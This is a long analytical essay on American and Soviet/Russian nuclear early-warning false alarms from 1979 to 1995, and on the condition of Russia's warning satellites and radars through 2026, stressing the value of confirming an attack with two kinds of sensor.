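Both sides want a command system that can survive an attack. They disagree about how much the silo missiles add to deterrence when the submarines would survive anyway. Blair's side has the better argument. The option adds a little doubt to an attacker's plans, but the attacker already has to account for submarines it cannot find. Keeping the option also means accepting a small chance that the United States starts a nuclear war by mistake, which the two-sensor rule reduces but does not eliminate.

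Keeping the option also affects Presidents who would never use it, because it creates the deadline at minute 17. Without that deadline, officers could wait for more radar tracks and, if necessary, for reports of nuclear explosions. A President would still have to leave Washington quickly or make sure a successor could take command, but a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary evacuation instead of a nuclear launch.

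## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American crews dealt with at least eight missile warnings that were false or overstated the threat. In one, a falling piece of rocket registered on radar as a missile. In another, Soviet missiles were in the air but were not heading for North America. The other six came from test data or a computer fault. A second kind of sensor is a good check on a radar error, but a false message created further along the warning system can look as if every sensor had detected an attack. Officers had to find out what the sensors themselves had detected to expose such a message.

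### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the warning screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. NORAD's computers passed warnings on automatically, so the same attack appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The missiles were part of a simulated attack that had entered the live display.

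The fullest early account is a secret memo from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, to President Carter. Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the President.

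Officers at SAC and the Pentagon found inconsistencies in less than a minute, because some sensors reported to them directly as well as through NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater, the infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data to all four main command posts. The BMEWS radars, which would detect ICBMs coming over the Arctic, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's analysis of that data.

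The satellites and radars were both working. The satellites had reported no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

The officers took the fact that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected missiles as evidence against an attack, rather than waiting for one kind of sensor to confirm a report from the other. A single sensor might have detected nothing because it had broken down, but that was a poor explanation when both kinds detected nothing and were known to be working.

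Aircraft took off before the alarm ended. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a President could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the President or the Secretary of Defense.

The press blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. Software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and it reached the regular warning display for reasons nobody fully explained. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

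Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for software tests, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. NORAD was therefore testing software on the system it relied on for real warnings.

### Disputes about the November alarm

According to a headline in another National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles that an "Attack Was Underway". By Brown's account, however, the conference had dismissed the attack at least two minutes earlier, and inconsistencies had begun to appear at NORAD itself after about one minute.

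The times in the two accounts may be counted from different moments, or NORAD may have been slower to reject the warning than the officers at SAC and the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the quoted words record a commander's judgement or an automatic message. That December, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. This supports Brown's account, but both he and the officers were defending the warning system, and he presumably relied on what NORAD had told him. If NORAD did conclude that an attack was under way, it did so after others had already rejected the warning, even though it was the command responsible for assessing attacks.

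Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went on alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no American nuclear force raised its alert level. Brown's version seems more likely, since he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and not for publication. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft in June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two alarms.

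The alarm also worried Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, who wrote to Carter on 14 November that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and received a dismissive reply. Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a 1979 memo for the State Department that false alerts of this kind were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Americans would be concerned to learn of a similar Soviet alarm. False alarms matter to both sides because an alarm in one country can lead to real aircraft movements that the other may detect.

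### Test data again in March 1980

Brown told Carter that a similar incident was no longer possible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days. Both cases appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), which includes a report by William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

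On 5 March 1980, a contractor's radar, PAVE PAWS West, was being tested before entering service. Its computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. NORAD called a missile display conference about a minute after the simulation began.

The next day, the test involved the ground station in Australia that received data from a DSP satellite. Someone there set a switch to the wrong position, and the station sent test data as if it were real. NORAD called a conference within four minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed the operator in Australia, while Perry blamed an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, for giving the wrong order.

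Neither error caused any forces to move. For the second test, the organisers had told all participants 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights at NORAD and opened a telephone line between the users. The false data still got through, but because of these precautions the people who received it already had an explanation for it.

The simulated attack of 9 November appeared in NORAD's display, so data sent directly from the sensors could expose it. The false data of 5 and 6 March instead came from a radar's own computer and a satellite's own ground station. A direct line from either site could have given SAC the same false report that NORAD had. A telephone call to the site would still have exposed the error, because the staff knew they were running a test, and so would a check against the other kind of sensor.

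### The faulty chip of May and June 1980

The next alarms came from NORAD's multiplexer, a device that only put the results of NORAD's analysis into a standard format and sent them to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, it continuously sent a message in the same format it would use during an attack. The spaces for the numbers of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles normally contained zeros.

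A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. A single changed bit can do this, because zero is 0000 in binary and two is 0010. The fault was intermittent, and Hart and Goldwater say it affected different positions in the message and different command posts at random. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and the error could vanish a moment later.

The message was meant to give the number of missiles after NORAD had analysed the data from all its sensors, so one chip could produce a count that appeared to combine satellite and radar findings. An officer could not tell from the count which sensors, if any, had detected the missiles.

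A minor version of the fault appeared on 28 May, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). SAC and the alternate command centre in Maryland received reports of different numbers of missiles at different times, while the screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none.

On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty officer still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines, because his instructions required this after any indication of an attack.

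The display soon cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. Then SAC's screens showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD could not see the false counts because it had no display of what it was transmitting.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. The last two clues depended on luck. If the chip had failed more steadily, every post might have received the same plausible number, and only the sensor data would have contradicted it.

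The duty officer at the Pentagon was convinced that there was no attack, but called a threat assessment conference to make sure that everyone knew it. By Budura's timeline, the officer called the conference about 25 minutes after the first false display, and it lasted about six minutes. Preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off was a normal part of such a conference. The conference had the unintended effect of sending the aircraft into the air, even though NORAD's commander had just confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The President's emergency aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

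NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, sending false warnings of an ICBM attack to SAC and the Pentagon. SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference, and the President's emergency aircraft did not move.

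The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but not conclusive. Laboratories examined it closely and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. Ford Aerospace and NORAD engineers concluded from their analysis that the chip was responsible. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce, so this is only weak evidence against the engineers' conclusion.

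### Brzezinski's night call

A well-known story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became Secretary of Defense, and Gates says he heard it from Brzezinski. In the story, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles are on their way, then calls again to say that the number is 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom calls a third time and says that other warning systems have detected nothing.

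Writers disagree about the date of the call. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) both date it to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) tells the story in almost the same words as IPS but dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The June date fits much better. The November alarm came in the morning, according to the press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), whereas the alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. and ended at about three. The faulty chip also produced twos and zeros, the only digits in 2,200, although 250 contains a five. A National Security Archive headline quotes Odom as saying that he had monitored the June conference call and found it "eerie". The main evidence for November is that Gates blamed exercise tapes, but he may have confused the causes of the two alarms.

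Even with the right date, the story is hard to reconcile with the official timeline. The command posts had concluded that the data was false before the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference on 3 June. Odom may have heard about the alarm earlier by another route; otherwise it is hard to see why he would have told Brzezinski that an all-out attack was under way. Brzezinski's account to Gates may also have become more dramatic over the years.

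### The Mount Hebo radar

On 3 October 1979, the warning radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. It had actually detected part of a rocket that was in low orbit and about to fall back to Earth. The usual way to identify an orbiting object is to check that its predicted path does not meet the ground, but this test is much less useful when the object is coming down.

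Odom received a call at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he describes wondering how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

Dual phenomenology should catch this kind of error. The falling rocket produced a real radar echo, but no missile had been launched, so there was no exhaust for a satellite to detect. Satellites normally detect a submarine missile before radar does, so when Mount Hebo reported, officers should already have been able to see that the satellites had detected no launch. NORAD still held a threat assessment conference. Officers may have put less trust in the lack of a satellite detection because some Soviet submarine missiles were dim enough for the satellites to miss.

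Hart and Goldwater do not explain how officers resolved the alarm. According to Marsh, by 1985 a centre in Cheyenne Mountain checked suspicious objects against the more than 4,000 already known to be in space. For a falling rocket, this check could be quicker and more decisive than waiting for another sensor.

### Real missiles from the Kurile Islands

On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time (15 March GMT), American sensors detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Hart and Goldwater list four missiles, fired to train Soviet troops. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) mentions only two.

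Officers used the word "fan" for the area where a missile might land, which is large early in its flight. For one of the Kurile missiles, the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, when further data showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Checking satellites against radars could not have shown this warning to be unreal, because the missiles existed and both kinds of sensor would have detected them. The officers needed a better prediction of where the missiles would land, which a radar might have provided by tracking them for longer.

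Forces again moved before the warning was known to be false. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the President's emergency aircraft began to roll as the conference opened. Odom thought the officers might have managed without the conference but were prudent to call it. That seems fair, since the information that ended the alarm did not exist when they called it.

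### How often crews held conferences

NORAD recorded how many conferences it held, and Marsh published the figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
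| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979. For the first half of 1980, they count 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. They also list the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, held on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. Barrett and colleagues give matching totals, but these probably come from the same NORAD records, so they are not independent confirmation.

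Marsh's statement that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch fits only the November and June alarms among the four named conferences. At Mount Hebo the site itself produced the false report, and the Kurile launches were real.

The right-hand column also leaves out most of the system's internal errors. Between November 1979 and June 1980, false data entered the warning system at least six times, but only two of those led to a threat assessment conference. Even if the three alarms of May and June count as one fault, there were four faults in about seven months. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. They were estimating, because NORAD had not kept records of such errors before June 1980.

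These internal errors matter more than the total number of conferences in calculating the risk of a false confirmation, because one fault can affect the reports from both kinds of sensor.

A computer fault could also coincide with a real event. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the false alarms could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. In the first half of 1980, there were about 12 routine conferences a day. If the events that prompted them had been spread evenly over time, there would have been about an 8 percent chance of at least one occurring during any ten-minute alarm. Many of these conferences concerned changes to the sensors, and a single test launch would not have looked like an attack by hundreds of missiles. But a launch would have deprived officers of their simplest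 evidence that an alarm was false, the fact that the sensors had detected nothing.

NORAD called no threat assessment conferences after 1980, which is encouraging, but it had also changed how it used them. According to Marsh, if a sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a computer failure before calling a conference. Some faults that would have appeared in the right-hand column in 1980 might therefore not appear there in 1983.

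### What changed afterwards

Most of the reforms made it easier to compare what the sensors had detected with what the command posts were receiving. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that went off if one of them reported attacking missiles. It also stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. The new test message contained only the status of the communications system, so a faulty chip had no missile counts to alter.

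Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message has changed on the way. The check cannot catch an error that was in the message before the first calculation, so NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input.

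SAC also changed its instructions so that its duty officer no longer had to send crews to their aircraft after every indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. Budura describes the new condition for sending crews as medium or high confidence from NORAD, or direct data from the satellites or a PAVE PAWS radar.

Direct data from one kind of sensor was therefore still enough to prepare the bombers. This may explain why the Aerospace Defense Command worried about the false satellite reports of April 1981. The new instruction protected SAC from errors in NORAD's messages but not from errors in the sensor data. That was reasonable for a step SAC could reverse, because waiting for a second sensor might have used up the few minutes bombers had to escape a submarine attack.

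NORAD also got its separate test computer, the reform that dealt most directly with the cause of the November alarm. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, outside Cheyenne Mountain and with no electrical connection to it.

By 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the standard procedure included contacting the sensor sites. This is useful because the crew at a site can check their own equipment and may know about a test or a fault. However, it does not add a second kind of sensor, and the Mount Hebo crew might well have confirmed that their radar had detected something.

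Officials and critics drew different lessons from the alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and that the system had worked because people had recognised the computers' errors. Sagan thought officials were too ready to blame a cheap chip or a careless employee for weaknesses in the design. He is right about the design. Chips fail, and NORAD had built a system in which one failed chip could send SAC a false warning of attack without NORAD knowing. But the reforms corrected that weakness, so the officials had learned more than their public statements suggested.

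The senators also raised the opposite danger, that a real attack might follow a burst of false data. They found that there had been "an air of confusion" on 3 June even after officers had agreed that the missiles did not exist. Crews searching for a computer fault might have taken longer to believe a real warning.

The senators recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. Nobody they consulted disagreed, although they noted little formal study of the question. If Blair is right that Strategic Command has since become more central to assessing an attack, the separation is now weaker than the senators wanted.

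### The alarms compared

| Case | Origin of the error | Did two kinds of sensor agree? | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Mount Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile | No, only the radar is known to have reported a launch | Not stated by Hart and Goldwater |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack entered NORAD's live display | No, satellites and radars had detected nothing | Comparison with direct sensor data, in under six minutes by Brown's account |
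| 5 March 1980 | Computer at PAVE PAWS West classed a simulated target as real | No | NORAD recognised the test error immediately |
| 6 March 1980 | Wrong switch position at a DSP ground station in Australia | No | The test team recognised the error |
| 15 March 1980 | Real Soviet launches with an early impact prediction that included North America | Not recorded, but agreement would not have shown that the missiles were harmless | Further data placed the impacts in Kamchatka, five minutes into the conference |
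| 28 May 1980 | Faulty chip in NORAD's message equipment, according to Budura | No sensor detection recorded | Not recorded |
| 3 June 1980 | The same chip | No, neither kind had detected anything | Sensor data, inconsistent displays and NORAD's confirmation, after about half an hour |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip, during an attempt to reproduce the fault | No, neither kind had detected anything | Sensor data and NORAD's assessment, within minutes |

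## Soviet and Russian practice: the alarms of 1983 and 1995

The Soviet Union also built infrared satellites and ground radars, but experts disagree about what evidence its leaders needed before ordering a launch. By one account, radar had to confirm the satellite warning, while another holds that the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Each kind of sensor has caused a well-known false alarm on its own. In September 1983 the satellites gave warning of missiles that did not exist, and in January 1995 a radar tracked a real but harmless rocket.

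### Oko and the radars

Soviet early-warning radars at Olenegorsk in the Russian Arctic and Skrunda in Latvia entered service in 1970, probably to support Moscow's missile defences, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). A 1972 plan added satellites to detect launches and assigned the radars to track warheads as they approached. Podvig notes that the two layers used different physical principles and that radar could give a better estimate of the size of an attack.

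The satellite system, Oko ("eye"), sent its images to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. Each satellite followed a long elliptical orbit and could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the fields at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all.

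The early satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried charges that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military put Oko on full duty in 1982, although it still had software problems.

Both layers had gaps. Oko's designers chose not to cover submarine missiles because they did not think these missiles alone seriously threatened Soviet strategic forces. The radars did not cover the approaches from the north and northwest, according to Podvig (2003) in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. He argues that Soviet commanders could accept this gap because they wanted warning of a massive attack, which at least some of the radars would detect. They expected that enough weapons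 would survive a small attack for them to retaliate.

### What a launch order required

The clearest statement of a Soviet two-sensor rule comes from a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who was responsible for their control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, summarizes the interview. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that commanders did not consider it confirmed until radar had verified the trajectory, about 14 minutes before impact.

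Korobushin thought this left enough time to launch. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, nearly three minutes would remain. He concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to launch while the enemy's missiles were still in flight.

Podvig disagrees. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), a post on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he argues that a warning could at most have led the leaders to issue a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to retaliate. Nobody would have launched until sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track. An earlier post on the blog, *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (2015), calls this arrangement "a dual phenomenology of sorts".

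This dispute is partly about words, because the two men use the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* differently. Korobushin uses it for a launch before the first warhead lands, while Podvig uses it for a launch after the first explosions, with missiles that have survived because even a well-coordinated strike cannot hit every target at once. Podvig says that the Soviet Union began preparing for this option only in the 1980s. They also disagree about the plan itself, since Korobushin's 14-minute calculation makes sense only for a launch before impact.

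Podvig seems to have changed his mind about launch on warning. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he called the ability to launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence policies, but by 2003 he was arguing that the Soviet Union had never treated it as the primary option. Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the American and Russian presidents in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) to abandon launch on warning together, which implies that he thought Russia still had the option. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever explicitly said that it would retaliate only after an attack.

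Korobushin knew the control system firsthand, but his main argument is that nobody would have paid for such speed without meaning to use it. A government could also pay for speed to keep an option open. Hines and colleagues generally tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but this interview took place in the office of Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, who joined in. Podvig's best argument is that Korobushin's 14 minutes apply to ICBMs from the United States, while submarine missiles could arrive sooner and Oko could not detect their launch. The Soviet Union probably could have launched before impact if attacked with ICBMs alone, but this does not show that its leaders planned to.

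Korobushin also described the Dead Hand, a system that would send launch codes to the remaining missiles if an attack had destroyed the leadership. A combination of three physical effects (light, radioactivity and air pressure) would confirm the attack and trigger the system. He said it was automatic, which Podvig denies. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. But Kataev said his department regarded the early 1980s as "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night, which makes Korobushin's answer less reassuring.

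### September 1983: five missiles on the screen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15 when the system reported an American missile. It then reported four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Podvig attributes the 1983 alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. Based on the launch and failure dates he lists, seven Oko satellites appear to have been working that day, and more than one of them would have had the American missile fields in view for most of it. A geostationary satellite, which could have provided a steady second view, did not join them until 1984.

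Petrov had good reasons to distrust the report. He was a software engineer who spent much of his time adjusting Oko's programs, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. Smaller telescopes on the satellites also gave operators a separate, wider view, which had not confirmed a launch. These telescopes were a useful check on the missile-detection software, but they flew on the same satellites and sent their images to the same station.

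Accounts of the alarm often add that radar had detected nothing. According to Physics Today, ground radar would have picked up the missiles "minutes later", and by Korobushin's figures the delay was about 16 minutes. Until then, radar would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were coming, so the lack of a radar report was not evidence against an attack. If Petrov made his call within a few minutes of the alarm, as the usual story implies, a second kind of sensor could not yet have helped him.

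An unnamed source quoted in The Moscow Times says the satellites detect a missile only about a minute before radar does. That might be true of a missile launched close to a radar, but not of one launched from the American interior.

Even after 16 minutes, radar might not have shown whether the attack was real. The large radar at Pechora, in northern Russia, did not begin operating until 1984, and five missiles might have passed through a gap in the older network, though hundreds could not have. The Soviet radars were therefore a much better check on a report of a massive attack than on the report of five missiles that Petrov received.

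Petrov's belief that a real attack would be larger was reasonable, but it was a judgement about American intentions, not about the sensors. It was also open to doubt. Korobushin told his interviewer that American exercises between 1982 and 1985 had included limited nuclear strikes, in some cases three to five selective strikes on Soviet territory. A report of five missiles would have fitted such a strike quite well. Soviet planners had never studied selective strikes of their own, he said, which may be why officers like Petrov learned to expect only a massive attack. Petrov's doubts about the software were a better reason to reject the alarm, because they concerned the reliability of the report itself.

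*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in Peace Magazine, reprints Petrov's more modest account of his decision: "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. As Podvig explains, the computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov's station, and only the people at the top could decide what to do. Korobushin and Podvig disagree about what further evidence a launch required, but in both accounts a satellite report alone was not enough.

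Petrov's judgement probably did more to end the alarm quickly than to prevent a launch. Without it, the alarm might have lasted until the radars could check it, and the General Staff might have issued the preliminary command, which would have raised the readiness of Soviet forces. American intelligence might have noticed the change. Podvig also admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

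Petrov's decision took courage because Oko's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the data. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn of automation bias, in which people surrender their own judgement to an automated system. Petrov trusted his own judgement instead. According to Peace Magazine, the investigators tried to blame the incident on human error. Senior officials were less willing to excuse the equipment, and Podvig reports that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

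### January 1995: a real rocket off Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and NASA scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian radar 470 miles (about 750 kilometres) away detected it, according to Gizmodo's *One of Russia’s Last Remaining Early-Warning Satellites Just Died*. That distance is consistent with the radar station at Olenegorsk.

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) gives its planned flight second by second. The third stage was to burn out after 55 seconds at a height of 57 kilometres, and the last after 93 seconds at 156 kilometres. The payload would then coast to 1,383 kilometres and come down 22 minutes after launch. An object 750 kilometres from a radar rises above the radar's horizon at a height of about 45 kilometres, so the radar could have detected the rocket within roughly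 a minute and tracked it while its last stage was burning.

Postol suggests that even a single rocket could be frightening because it might be the first step in a larger attack. An American submarine might fire one missile to set off a nuclear explosion high above the Russian radars, leaving them unable to detect the main attack behind it for tens of minutes. His example uses a one-megaton explosion at 1,350 kilometres, close to the greatest height the research rocket was due to reach. Petrov could dismiss five missiles because an attack should be larger, but an officer who feared that the radars were about to be blinded could not use that reasoning to dismiss one.

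If the rocket in the 1995 alarm had been the start of a large attack, missiles should also have been rising from the American silos. The satellites detected none, and Postol argues that this reassured the Russian officers.

The dates in Podvig's list indicate that the full number of nine satellites were working in elliptical orbits that day, with others in geosynchronous orbit. This is good evidence that the information was available, but it doesn't show that officers relied on it, and there seems to be no published testimony from anyone who did.

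The satellite information also covered only one kind of attack. Forden, Postol and colleagues conclude that Russian leaders could rule out an attack by silo-based missiles but could not reliably tell whether Trident submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific had fired. Suppose officers thought a blinding shot was equally likely to precede an attack from silos or one from submarines alone. If the satellites never missed a silo launch, the lack of a report would rule out the silo attack but not the submarine attack, so the odds of an attack would fall only by half.

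It is uncertain what the satellites could detect over the oceans, but in January 1995 Russia had at best partial and untried coverage of the Atlantic. Oko's sensors could detect a missile only against black space, which limited them to launches from the American fields. A newer type of satellite was meant to detect launches against the Earth's surface, an ability called look-down. Podvig believes that two of these satellites, both launched in 1992, could detect submarine launches in the Atlantic. But the military did not accept that part of the system until 1996, and he still considered the programme essentially experimental in 2002. No satellite ever occupied the positions planned for watching the Pacific.

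The radar itself may have provided better reassurance. Once the last stage had burned out, a few minutes of tracking should have shown that the payload was not going to land in Russia. This tracking would not immediately have ruled out an explosion high above the radar, but that danger would have passed as the rocket flew on without exploding.

### Relying on radar alone

A strict two-sensor rule would have classed the 1995 rocket as unconfirmed, because only radar had detected it. That result would have been correct, but partly for the wrong reason, since Oko could not detect a missile fired from the Norwegian Sea and would also have missed a real attack from there.

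A government whose satellites cannot detect launches from some waters faces the same choice as one that has lost its radars. It can insist on both kinds of sensor and never be able to confirm an attack from those waters before impact, or it can accept radar alone, in which case the rule protects only against false satellite reports.

Relying on radar also shortens the warning. Postol estimates that radar would give Russian leaders seven or eight minutes of warning of an attack by submarine-launched missiles. He estimates that Russia would need seven to 13 minutes to launch its own missiles after the attacking ones rose above the horizon. Podvig puts the flight time of a submarine-launched missile aimed at Moscow at 17 to 22 minutes, so satellites that detected its launch could more than double the warning.

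Postol argues that this weakness has forced Russia to adopt a posture in which its forces would launch automatically under certain conditions. Podvig argues that Russian commanders have long known how poor their warning is and do not base launch decisions on it. Podvig's view fits the Soviet history better, but his article is less reliable as a forecast. It predicted that Russia would never have a radar network capable of giving it early warning. By the end of 2017, three more radars had gone on duty, and a post listed in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* had announced that coverage would have no gaps. Russia has spent heavily on early warning, so it presumably expects to use it.

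The satellites have been harder to maintain. The table combines Podvig's histories with the counts on his blog.

| Date | Russian warning satellites thought to be working |
|---|---|
| January 1995 | Nine in elliptical orbits, with others in geosynchronous orbit |
| March 1998 | Three in elliptical orbits and one in geosynchronous orbit |
| Summer 2001 | None for almost four months |
| February 2015 | None |
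| January 2024 | Four |
| March 2025 | Three |
| December 2025 | One, an estimate that Podvig soon questioned |

In 2001, a fire damaged the control station at Serpukhov-15, which lost contact with all four satellites then working. More satellites would not have prevented this common-cause failure, because they would have depended on the same station.

### Satellites and radars in 2025 and 2026

Oko's successor, known as EKS or Kupol ("dome"), uses satellites named Tundra in elliptical orbits. Russia launched the first in November 2015. The fourth completed the minimum system, according to Shephard Media's *Russia revives early warning satellite system with enhanced capabilities*. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reports Podvig's estimate that by December 2025 only one of six satellites was still working, fewer than the minimum of four.

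He based this estimate on the satellites' orbits. An Oko satellite had to correct its orbit every 70 to 90 days to keep the American missile fields at the right angle, so one that stopped manoeuvring was almost certainly dead. *Russia’s Space-Based Missile Early-Warning Network May Shrink to One Tundra Satellite* (Kohanets, 2025) reported that at least one Tundra satellite had also stopped making routine corrections. Within days, however, Podvig acknowledged in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) that he might have judged them dead too soon. Tundra satellites apparently have look-down sensors, which would let them work from a wider range of positions.

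Estimates of how many satellites still work therefore depend partly on what the satellites can see. If they have look-down sensors, they may be able to detect submarine launches, and several may still be working. If they can detect missiles only against the background of space, as Postol believes, they cannot cover most of the ocean, and the ones that have stopped manoeuvring have probably failed. Postol infers this limit from their elliptical orbits. The orbits are weak evidence for it because, as Podvig explains in his 2002 history, look-down satellites in such orbits could help cover the polar regions.

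If only one satellite is working, Russia probably depends on radar alone for much of each day. An Oko satellite could watch the American missile fields for six hours a day. A Tundra satellite with look-down sensors could probably watch them for longer, but it would still spend part of each orbit out of position.

The radars are in better condition, although some have been attacked during the war in Ukraine. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. By August 2026 it was still not known whether they were working again. There were also reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk three days later, but it is unclear whether it caused any damage.

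Armavir is far from the Arctic routes that American ICBMs would take, so its loss would matter more for warning of missiles from the south. The uncertainty about the radars at Olenegorsk may matter more for coverage of the northern seas. The latest public satellite image of the new radar there, from 2021, shows a largely complete building, and it is unclear whether the older radar beside it still operates.

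## Merging sensor data by software and machine learning

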